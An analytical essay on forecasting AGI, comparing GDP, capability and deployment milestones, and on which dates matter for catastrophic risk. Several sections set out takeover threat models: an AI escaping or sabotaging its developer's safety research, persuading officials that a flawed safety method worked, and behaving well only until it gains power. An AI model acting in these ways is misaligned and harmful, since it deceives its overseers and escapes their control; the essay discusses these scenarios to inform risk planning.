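Suppose a family pays an adviser $200 for help with its taxes. The next year it gets equally good help from a free chatbot and spends the $200 on restaurant meals. The family now has both the advice and the meals. But if statisticians count only what the family paid for, they record $200 less advice, $200 more food, and no growth. If they counted the chatbot's help as the same service at a lower price, they would record a gain of $200. Counting only what families pay for also misses the benefit to a family that could never afford an adviser and now gets help from the chatbot.

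GDP also leaves out much of the value of better health. A drug that gives people ten more healthy years adds to GDP through its sales and any extra work patients do, but the years themselves have no price. If a cheap pill replaces a long course of hospital treatment, health care spending may even fall.

These omissions cannot explain why Amodei and the CBO differ, since both are talking about GDP. They matter when a company leader promises cures or abundance and an economist replies with a growth rate, because both could be right.

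GDP can also move for reasons that have little to do with how useful AI is. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that large cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more than they did in 2026. The macroeconomists surveyed named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession. Such a collapse could lower GDP even while people were using AI more than ever.

### The 2030 scenarios and the models of late 2026

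With four years left before the date in the survey, AI had already reached different scenarios in different fields:

| Field | Evidence from late 2026 | Closest scenario for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow | Rapid |
| Software, in tests | A 50% time horizon of 27 hours | Between slow and moderate |
| Software, in use | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone | Approaching slow |
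| Office work | No model met Epoch AI's standard for staff on any task | Slow |
| Driving | Waymo carries passengers in 13 or 14 US cities or metropolitan areas | Slow |

On the curve used earlier for METR's results, with k = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on an eight-hour task, which is above the "half" in the slow scenario. Its chance on a 40-hour task is 40%, far below "almost all". If "almost all" means 90%, the horizon has to reach 360 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen in early 2028, or in 2029 if performance on real work lags behind performance on the tests by the 12 to 16 months estimated earlier.

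No single label fits this mixture of capabilities, and an economist's answer depends on which field they think matters most for growth. Superhuman mathematics may do little for GDP as long as office agents still need constant checking.

A higher chance of rapid progress would also raise the economists' growth forecasts less than an AI researcher might expect. If they raised that chance from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else, their average forecast would go from 2.5% to 2.8%. Something like this may already have happened. Karger and colleagues report that a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than their own respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which EconoTimes reported in October, roughly four in five people in each group thought that the end of 2030 would closely resemble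 2026.

Deployment and productivity figures would test the economists' view more directly than further gains in capability would. Under slow progress, the economists expected AI to assist with 8% of working hours at the start of 2030 and labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year. Under rapid progress, they expected 24% and 3.2%. If AI-assisted hours reach 24% and productivity growth is well above 3.2%, the economists will have underestimated how much each AI-assisted hour adds to productivity. If the hours stay near 8% while models keep improving, the companies will have been wrong about deployment.

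## Choosing the date that matters for catastrophic risk

Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe needs to know how much time is left to act. In the October 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo calls the end of that time the point of no return, the day when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

That day could come years before an AI controls anything. In one of his examples, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, and rivals are about to deploy their own. The rivals' systems might take years to conquer the world, but it would already be too late to stop them. In another example, weak AIs spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks efforts to slow AI development.

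### Why the danger could come before the growth

Two months later, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that world output is a poor guide to this date:

1. Faster world growth would be an effect of AI's capabilities. He thinks nothing else is likely to cause it within twenty years.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of its capabilities.
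3. The two effects may need different capabilities, which could arrive in either order.
4. Each effect follows its capability after a different lag.
5. The two dates will therefore be close only if the capabilities and the lags happen to match, and anyone who expects this has to explain why.

With invented dates:

| Effect | Capability arrives | Lag | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster world growth | 2031 | 9 years | 2040 |
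| Point of no return | 2035 | 1 year | 2036 |

The point of no return comes four years before the growth, even though the capability behind it arrives four years after the capability behind the growth. If firms needed only three years to put the 2031 systems to work, growth would come first, in 2034.

So far the argument shows only that the order is uncertain. Kokotajlo also thinks the point of no return will probably come first, and he supports this with a list of scenarios, several of which depend on cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs $1 million a day might be enough to steer a political faction. Newman estimated that costs fall tenfold every two years, and at that rate the system would take eight years to reach $100 a day.

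Political and military action can also be faster than economic change. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas raising world growth might require designing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. An AI might not need to conquer anyone. If its developer had used a defective safety method, the AI would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, and respected people would already be telling them so.

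In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, so economic output stays on trend while the technology advances. Research could also move so fast that a much more dangerous system exists before firms finish adopting the one that would have raised growth. Kokotajlo adds that destroying civilisation may be easier than enriching it. He thinks dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

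An AI could outwit governments and yet earn too little to show up in economic growth figures. AI companies' revenue has already risen several-fold without visibly affecting economic growth. Still, Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

### European conquest as a precedent

His historical example is European expansion. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks people outside Europe had passed their point of no return by then. World growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

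The example is strongest for the Americas, though technology was only part of the cause there. Epidemics killed much of the population, and Cortés had tens of thousands of indigenous allies. The example is weaker for Asia and Africa, where many of the decisive conquests came during or after the acceleration in growth. In 1700 the Mughal emperor ruled most of India, and Britain's major conquests there began only in the 1750s. European states took most of Africa's interior after 1880, with steamships, quinine and machine guns.

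By 1700, Europeans had been sending armed ships across the oceans for two centuries and had built forts and ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. They conquered before world growth accelerated, but after they had put their technology to wide use. The precedent therefore supports Kokotajlo's case against using GDP, but not the idea that a newly invented AI could take over at once.

Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on the analogy, because it is unclear which part of it corresponds to an AI with the wrong goals. He later wrote that he takes Christiano's objection to the precedent seriously, but he did not explain what the objection was.

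### Whether the economy will give a warning

In a 2021 exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would have large economic effects before it became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an AI catastrophe, expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly" because of regulation and bureaucracy. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait was for permission. AI that translated perfectly would not abolish immigration law, and AI that could build houses would still need planning consent. On this view, AI stays out of most of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around these barriers, and by then it is also powerful enough to kill everyone.

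Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries, with trillions of dollars invested before it became so dangerous. He said it could add a lot of value in factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all would. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy one before a substantially better version existed.

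Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people started using AI to speed up AI research after a period when they could not or would not do so, for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Unused capability would have built up during that period. A long ban on using AI in AI research might have this effect, but a ban on AI in hospitals would not.

Events since then have partly supported both. Coding assistants improved step by step and investment soared, as Christiano expected. But AI has sped up AI research before it has sped up the economy. Christiano sketched a sequence in which AI makes the whole field's research twice as fast, then doubles that speed after six months and again after three more. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the whole sequence fits into a year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic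 1.7 times as fast. If the whole field reached a twofold speed-up in 2027 and then followed Christiano's sketch, there would be no time for world output to complete a four-year doubling first. His economic warning would come in time only if something such as a chip shortage slowed the research.

### How long people can still intervene

In "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines", Matthew Barnett counted slow deployment and regulation among his reasons. If the point of no return comes before wide deployment, those delays may not give people more time to prevent a catastrophe. The best argument for planning by the deployment date is that people can still intervene until a technology is widely influential. A regulator can suspend a licence, as California did with Cruise, and a hospital can stop using a tool that misses too many cases. Slow deployment also gives people time to discover a system's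 faults while few depend on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by separating capability from power. However clever a system is, it has little power unless people put it in charge of money, machines or decisions. They expect organisations to demand good results on minor tasks before handing over important ones. This is normal practice, but it would do little to protect against an AI that behaved well only until it had more power.

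The reply fails if an AI can achieve its goals soon after its developer builds it. It also depends on what "widely influential" means, because the parts of the economy that matter for growth may not be the ones that matter for risk. A company that lets an AI run its research gives that AI influence over every later system, even if no hospital or law firm uses it. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. The legal delays estimated earlier for doctors' work therefore belong in a growth forecast but not in a forecast of this risk, whereas a limit on AI chips would delay both the growth and the risk.

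The blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for these events in *My AI Opinions*:

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 |
| Time from then until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years |
| Time from then until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
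| Time from then until the point of no return | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |

The last three rows are all relative to the event in the top row. Alexander's point of no return comes when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He thinks this probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or an even stronger AI with some unknown amount of use. In the future he considers most likely, growth soars in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes around the same time.

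Alexander's figures allow the point of no return to come before or after wide deployment, although he seems to disagree with Kokotajlo. He gives the same numbers for both. If the two lags varied independently, the point of no return would come before AI did half of knowledge work in about half of cases. Someone who accepted his forecast and waited for wide deployment before acting would then have about an even chance of being too late.

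### What AI would need to survive without people

To keep running for long after human extinction, AIs would also have to reach Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency beforehand. With nobody left to help, they would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and build the robots that do all this.

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee, Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%, with a median estimate of fifty years. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them but were still not common six years later. Humanoid robots also have clumsy hands and need frequent repairs. He would allow ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to 100 million to a billion affordable, durable robots. Another obstacle is that much of what chip workers know is not written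 down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or that AIs will work it out by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves.

The date when AI becomes self-sufficient is a poor one to plan by, because an AI could take control much earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work. Lee thinks a society where AI makes the major decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he doubts anyone would put up with it. Extinction from other causes could also come before self-sufficiency, for example from an engineered pathogen that people release or an AI that does not care about its own survival.

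### Risks sorted by the stage they depend on

No single date covers all of these dangers:

| Stage the risk depends on | Examples | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival and internal use | An AI sabotages its developer's safety research or escapes; a developer or government uses it to seize power | Controls inside the company; outside inspection; limits on training |
| Theft or release | A terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen; criminals use it to break into banks | Security; safeguards in the product; fixing weaknesses before release |
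| Wide deployment | People gradually lose control of institutions; mass unemployment; one fault disables many services | Regulation; slower adoption; keeping people able to take over |

Capability arrival and internal use usually fall close together, because a developer tests a new system by running it. An AI that nobody runs can't do anything, but thieves can still copy it. For risks from theft, the release date is therefore only the latest date by which outsiders get the system. If a developer keeps a dangerous system private for three years and thieves have a 15% chance of stealing it each year, the chance that they get it before release is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Another developer may also build something similar and release it sooner.

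Some risks can arise at more than one stage. Highly persuasive AI might mislead a few officials while its developer is still testing it, or damage public debate once millions of people use it. A forecaster has to say which version of the risk they mean before giving a date.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In late 2026, a capability had serious consequences before anyone outside its developers could use it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods.

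Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies had already announced on 2 December that the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity firms rose.

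All this happened at the stage of internal use. A forecaster watching adoption surveys or productivity figures would have seen nothing. The discoveries had not hurt anyone, since an attacker would still have to obtain or repeat them, but they had started a race between attackers and the people replacing the old cryptography. In simplified form,

years of exposure = max(0, M − R)

where M is the year in which an organisation finishes moving to the new cryptography and R is the year in which an attacker first has the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Suppose, with an invented date, that a hostile group finds the same weaknesses at the start of 2028. The two companies would be safe from new attacks that use them, but a bank that finished at the start of 2031 would be exposed for three years.

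Slow deployment makes this risk worse because the defence is the technology that has to be deployed. A forecaster who expects organisations to adopt new technology slowly should therefore expect the period of exposure to last longer rather than to start later. Estimating R is hard, partly because the companies are also keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. Anthropic points out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

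### Gradual loss of control and mass unemployment

Some losses of control would have no clear date. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might fade over several years, and that this may already have begun. Suppose a government lets AI draft its rules, then assess benefit claims, then allocate its budget. At first, it could reverse each step. Ten years later, few officials remember how to do the work, and no minister would dare switch the systems off because that would stop payments to millions of people, even though the government still has the legal power to do it.

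This risk depends on how heavily institutions use AI and whether people can still do the work themselves. National averages would be a poor guide because AI might do only a tenth of all work in a country but most of the work in its tax office, army or electricity grid. A better warning sign is how long an institution could operate with its AI switched off. If a power company can operate without AI for a month this year but only for a day next year, people are losing control even if the AI has never made a mistake.

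Mass unemployment also depends on wide deployment, since employers have to use AI in place of workers. Unemployment of nearly 12%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would do great harm, but it would not be a point of no return by itself, because voters could still choose to tax AI companies and fund benefits. It could lead to one if people lost their influence over governments. Workers can strike, and governments depend on them for taxes and for soldiers. If AI and robots supplied the labor, tax revenue and military force, governments would have less reason to listen to people. That may happen decades after the first large job losses, because AI and robots would have to do physical work too.

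### Matching the date to the decision

For any protective measure, the useful date is the one after which the measure would no longer work. The latest time to begin is that date minus the time the measure takes:

| Measure | Event that makes it too late | Stage to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Secure an AI company's models against theft | Thieves can take a dangerous system | Capability arrival |
| Set rules for AI that does AI research | Staff can no longer check its work | Internal use |
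| Replace weak cryptography | An attacker has the method | Theft, release or a rival's discovery |
| Stockpile protective masks and vaccines | Outsiders have AI that can help design a pathogen | Theft or release |
| Keep staff who can run the electricity grid without AI | The last people with the skills have left | Depth of use in that sector |
| Reform unemployment benefits | Job losses exceed what the old system can handle | Deployment across the economy |

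A median is usually the wrong date to use in this calculation. Suppose a company's security project takes three years and has to finish before AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the company plans to finish in 2034, Alexander's median, it has a 50% chance of being late. If it starts at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2029, the chance is still about a third, assuming a straight line between his 25% and 50% dates. How much earlier to start depends on the costs. If starting now wastes $10 million when the danger turns out to be distant, and being late costs $200 million, starting now is worthwhile if waiting adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of being late.

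Plans that take years to produce results need the opposite check, which is how likely they are to produce them in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives outreach to high school students as an example of work that is most valuable if timelines are long. If such a programme takes fifteen years to produce experienced researchers, and a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that the point of no return is more than fifteen years away, the programme is worth at most 40% of what it would be worth with unlimited time. It may still be worth funding, but a forecast that growth will not take off until 2050 does not raise that 40%.

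## Writing a milestone that keeps the stages apart, and judging whether it has been met

A company securing its models against theft and a ministry reforming unemployment benefits need forecasts of different events, so they cannot share one question about "AGI". Someone writing a question for either of them has eight choices to make:

| Choice | One option and its advantage | Another option and its advantage |
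|---|---|---|
| Stage | Capability arrival gives the earliest notice | Deployment or impact is closer to what most people will experience |
| Access | Counting systems that only the developer can use covers risks from internal use | Requiring a product on sale lets outsiders test it |
| Cost limit | No limit catches the first system that works | A limit at a worker's pay shows when employers would want it |
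| Reliability | 50% is enough where a person checks the result | 99% or more suits work that nobody checks |
| Country | One country has one set of national statistics | The whole world includes progress that a national question would miss |
| Level of use | The share of firms using AI is easy to survey | The share of work AI does says more about output |
| Data source | An existing statistic has a history to compare with | A new test or survey can match the question exactly |
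| Legal barriers | Ignoring them isolates the technology | Counting them gives the date when a buyer could use it |

Some options work only when combined with others. In September 2026, for example, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. A question that counts internal systems should also require an outside examiner, because otherwise only OpenAI could say whether the milestone had been met.

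Two questions with the same title can have different answers. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on when AI companies would go public. According to *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026), Kalshi's market settled when the company confirmed the offering and Polymarket's when the shares began trading. Those events are usually a day or two apart, but an AI company might announce a system years before selling it.

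The writer should also name who will judge whether the milestone has been met. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides unclear cases at Kalshi, while at Polymarket the owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of it. Voters therefore have a reason to vote the way they expect others to, which may not match the wording of the question.

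### "AGI by 2030" as three questions

With these choices made, "AGI by 2030" could become:

1. **Capability.** By 31 December 2030, will an AI system working alone have completed at least 90% of 500 office assignments to the standard that employers expect of staff, for no more than the staff would earn? The assignments come from 50 US occupations and take a person between a day and a month. A system that only its developer can use counts if an outside examiner runs the test. Legal barriers to using it do not matter.
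2. **Deployment.** By the same date, will systems that have passed this test be doing at least 20% of US office work, measured by the hours that employees would have needed? A named research group surveys employers to find out.
3. **Impact.** By the same date, will the answer to question 2 be yes, and will US output per hour have grown by an average of at least 4% a year over the latest three calendar years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics?

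The 4% threshold is twice the productivity growth economists expected if AI progress was slow. The third question leaves out whether AI caused the growth, because economists could argue about that for years.

The words "systems that have passed this test" link the second question to the first. Without them, a collection of weaker tools could satisfy the second question by doing 20% of office work before any system passed, much as Tax AI processed thousands of returns without a model that could do the whole job. A question about deployment of any kind of AI should omit the words, but a forecaster could then correctly give deployment a higher probability than capability.

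Here are one forecaster's invented probabilities for the three linked questions, with a second set for the same questions with a 2040 deadline:

| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50% | 80% |
| Deployment, if the capability has arrived | 20% | 75% |
| Deployment | 10% | 60% |
| Impact, if deployment has reached 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Impact | 3% | 30% |

The forecaster can check them in four ways:

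- **Order.** At any date, impact cannot be more likely than deployment, or deployment more likely than capability. For 2030, 3% is below 10%, which is below 50%.
- **Multiplication.** The chance of deployment is the chance of capability times the chance of deployment if the capability has arrived: 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 3% for impact. If the forecaster had put deployment at 20% and left the other two numbers alone, at least one of the three would have to change.
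- **Time.** The chance that a system has passed the test can only rise with a later deadline. The "if" rows can fall, because a later deadline also lets in systems that have only just arrived and have had no time to spread.
- **Lag.** Giving capability and deployment the same probability implies that if the capability arrives by the deadline, deployment is certain to follow by then too. Few people who do this mean it.

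Metaculus's two AGI questions pass the check on order. In July 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the "general" one. The gap had shrunk since the start of the year from about five and a half years to just over three.

### Whether AGI existed at the start of 2026

In the last days of 2025, according to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), some technology commentators on X agreed that AGI had arrived. Updates to Claude Code had made it much more reliable at complex programming tasks. A judge could have handled their claim in three steps:

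1. Choose one written definition.
2. Imagine that everyone uses the system wherever it can do the work. If the system still falls short of the definition, it lacks the ability, and the answer is no.
3. Otherwise, check whatever else the definition requires, such as a price, a public release or actual use.

Cotra was answering a claim by Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House. In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, Ball says that in a month coding agents, above all Claude Opus 4.5, had helped him automate his invoices, replicate three machine-learning papers and build a model to predict US corn yields. He thought the agents met "some definitions" of AGI, "yet the world is mostly unchanged", because people still had to work out how to use them. Ball was therefore claiming only that the capability had arrived, and an unchanged economy is not evidence against that.

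Cotra's reply was also about ability. She wrote that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She added that agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and doubted that better prompts or software around the model would fully fix this. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked the AI of early 2026 against four prominent definitions and reached the same conclusion. He thought it was worse than almost anyone at managing a project of more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

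By OpenAI's definition, the claim fails at the second step, because Opus 4.5 would not have outperformed people at most economically valuable work even if every firm had used it. Ball's more cautious claim about "some definitions" can still be true. Todd notes that such systems already counted as "emerging AGI" on a scale from Google DeepMind researchers, one level below "competent AGI", which has to match a typical skilled person. A February post titled *AGI is here* used criteria such as being able to plan and achieve goals, but without a required level of success, a judge could decide either way on whether a system meets them.

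The difference between stages did matter in one part of the dispute, when people asked why life is so normal if AGI is here. Ball answered that people had barely begun to use it, while Todd answered that AI still lacked important abilities. Both can be right, but only missing abilities count against a claim about capability.

### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

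The first step is already difficult because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man stated a definition. Huang had given one in March, the ability to create a $1 billion company. In Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), the analyst Gil Luria says this remains hypothetical until somebody builds such a company with AI. He is asking for evidence from use, which might come years after the ability.

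Under OpenAI's definition, Astra fails at the second step, like Opus 4.5, because none of its work in Epoch AI's October trial was good enough for an employer. OpenAI first offered the model to selected organisations and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, but these limits on access would have mattered only if Astra had passed the second step.

The best evidence for the claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software around the model and 62.7% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming AGI. In August, Nvidia had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public practice games from 30% to 100% by adding a lasting memory and a supervising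 program, without changing the model, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). If a milestone says only that a model "scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3", whether Astra meets it therefore depends on which software is used.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang, but uses criteria that Forrester had published in August 2025. Those criteria define the lowest level of AGI as a system that works within one field under close supervision. Publishing criteria in advance is good practice, and Astra may well meet them. But a system that needs close supervision does not meet OpenAI's definition, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

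Financial markets cannot establish whether Astra is AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real interest rates, which rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Astra hardly changed those rates, but if investors expected slow deployment, rates would have stayed about the same even if Astra could do every job.

### The objection that no threshold matters

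Narayanan and Kapoor think declaring AGI would be pointless even with a clear definition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written in 2025 when OpenAI's o3 model set off a similar debate, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, as Newman did. They add that the bomb changed world politics almost at once, whereas they expect AGI to spread slowly and so have no immediate effect.

A declaration would therefore be "not actionable". A business would still have to run careful trials to find out whether AI improved its work. A government that delayed a rival's AI by a few months would gain little if the benefits took decades to spread.

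They also doubt that anyone can write a good definition. If the definition refers to a system's inner workings, such as whether the system truly understands the world, nobody can observe them. If it refers to test scores, developers will train for the test. They object that OpenAI's definition refers to work in the real world, which depends on society as much as on the AI. For example, an AI cannot do everything a medical researcher does unless people let it run large experiments on patients.

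A clause that ignores legal barriers deals with the case of the medical researcher, but it doesn't answer the further point that nobody can be sure an AI would do well in real workplaces until it has spread through them. The capability question above has the same weakness because its 500 assignments are only a sample that somebody chose.

OpenAI and Microsoft's behaviour offers some support for the objection. They once tied Microsoft's rights to AGI, but under the April 2026 terms Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, a date that anyone can check.

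The main reply is that some decisions have to be made before the effects appear. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach a "critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that threshold if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. If OpenAI had waited for visible effects, it would have acted only after break-ins had occurred. For the same reason, Cotra says developers should not put off safety measures until AI can obviously survive without people.

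Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this: they want early warning of AI that rapidly improves itself, although they say definitions of AGI do not capture that ability. Their objection is strong when a firm is deciding whether to buy software and might use "AGI" as a signal, because the firm can run a trial and wait a year. It is much weaker against a threshold for one dangerous ability, with a response agreed in advance.

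### Faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| A capability question depends on deployment | The date moves when only a law has changed |
| The question sets no standard of reliability | One lucky success would settle it |
| The wording does not say what counts as the system | The same model passes with one set-up and fails with another |
| The data source measures something else | The answer changes when a survey rewords its question |
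| The forecaster has ignored the link between stages | Impact is more likely than deployment by the same date |
| The judge is adding requirements | A system passes, and the judge asks for something that the wording never mentioned |
| The definition is too vague | People agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about the answer |
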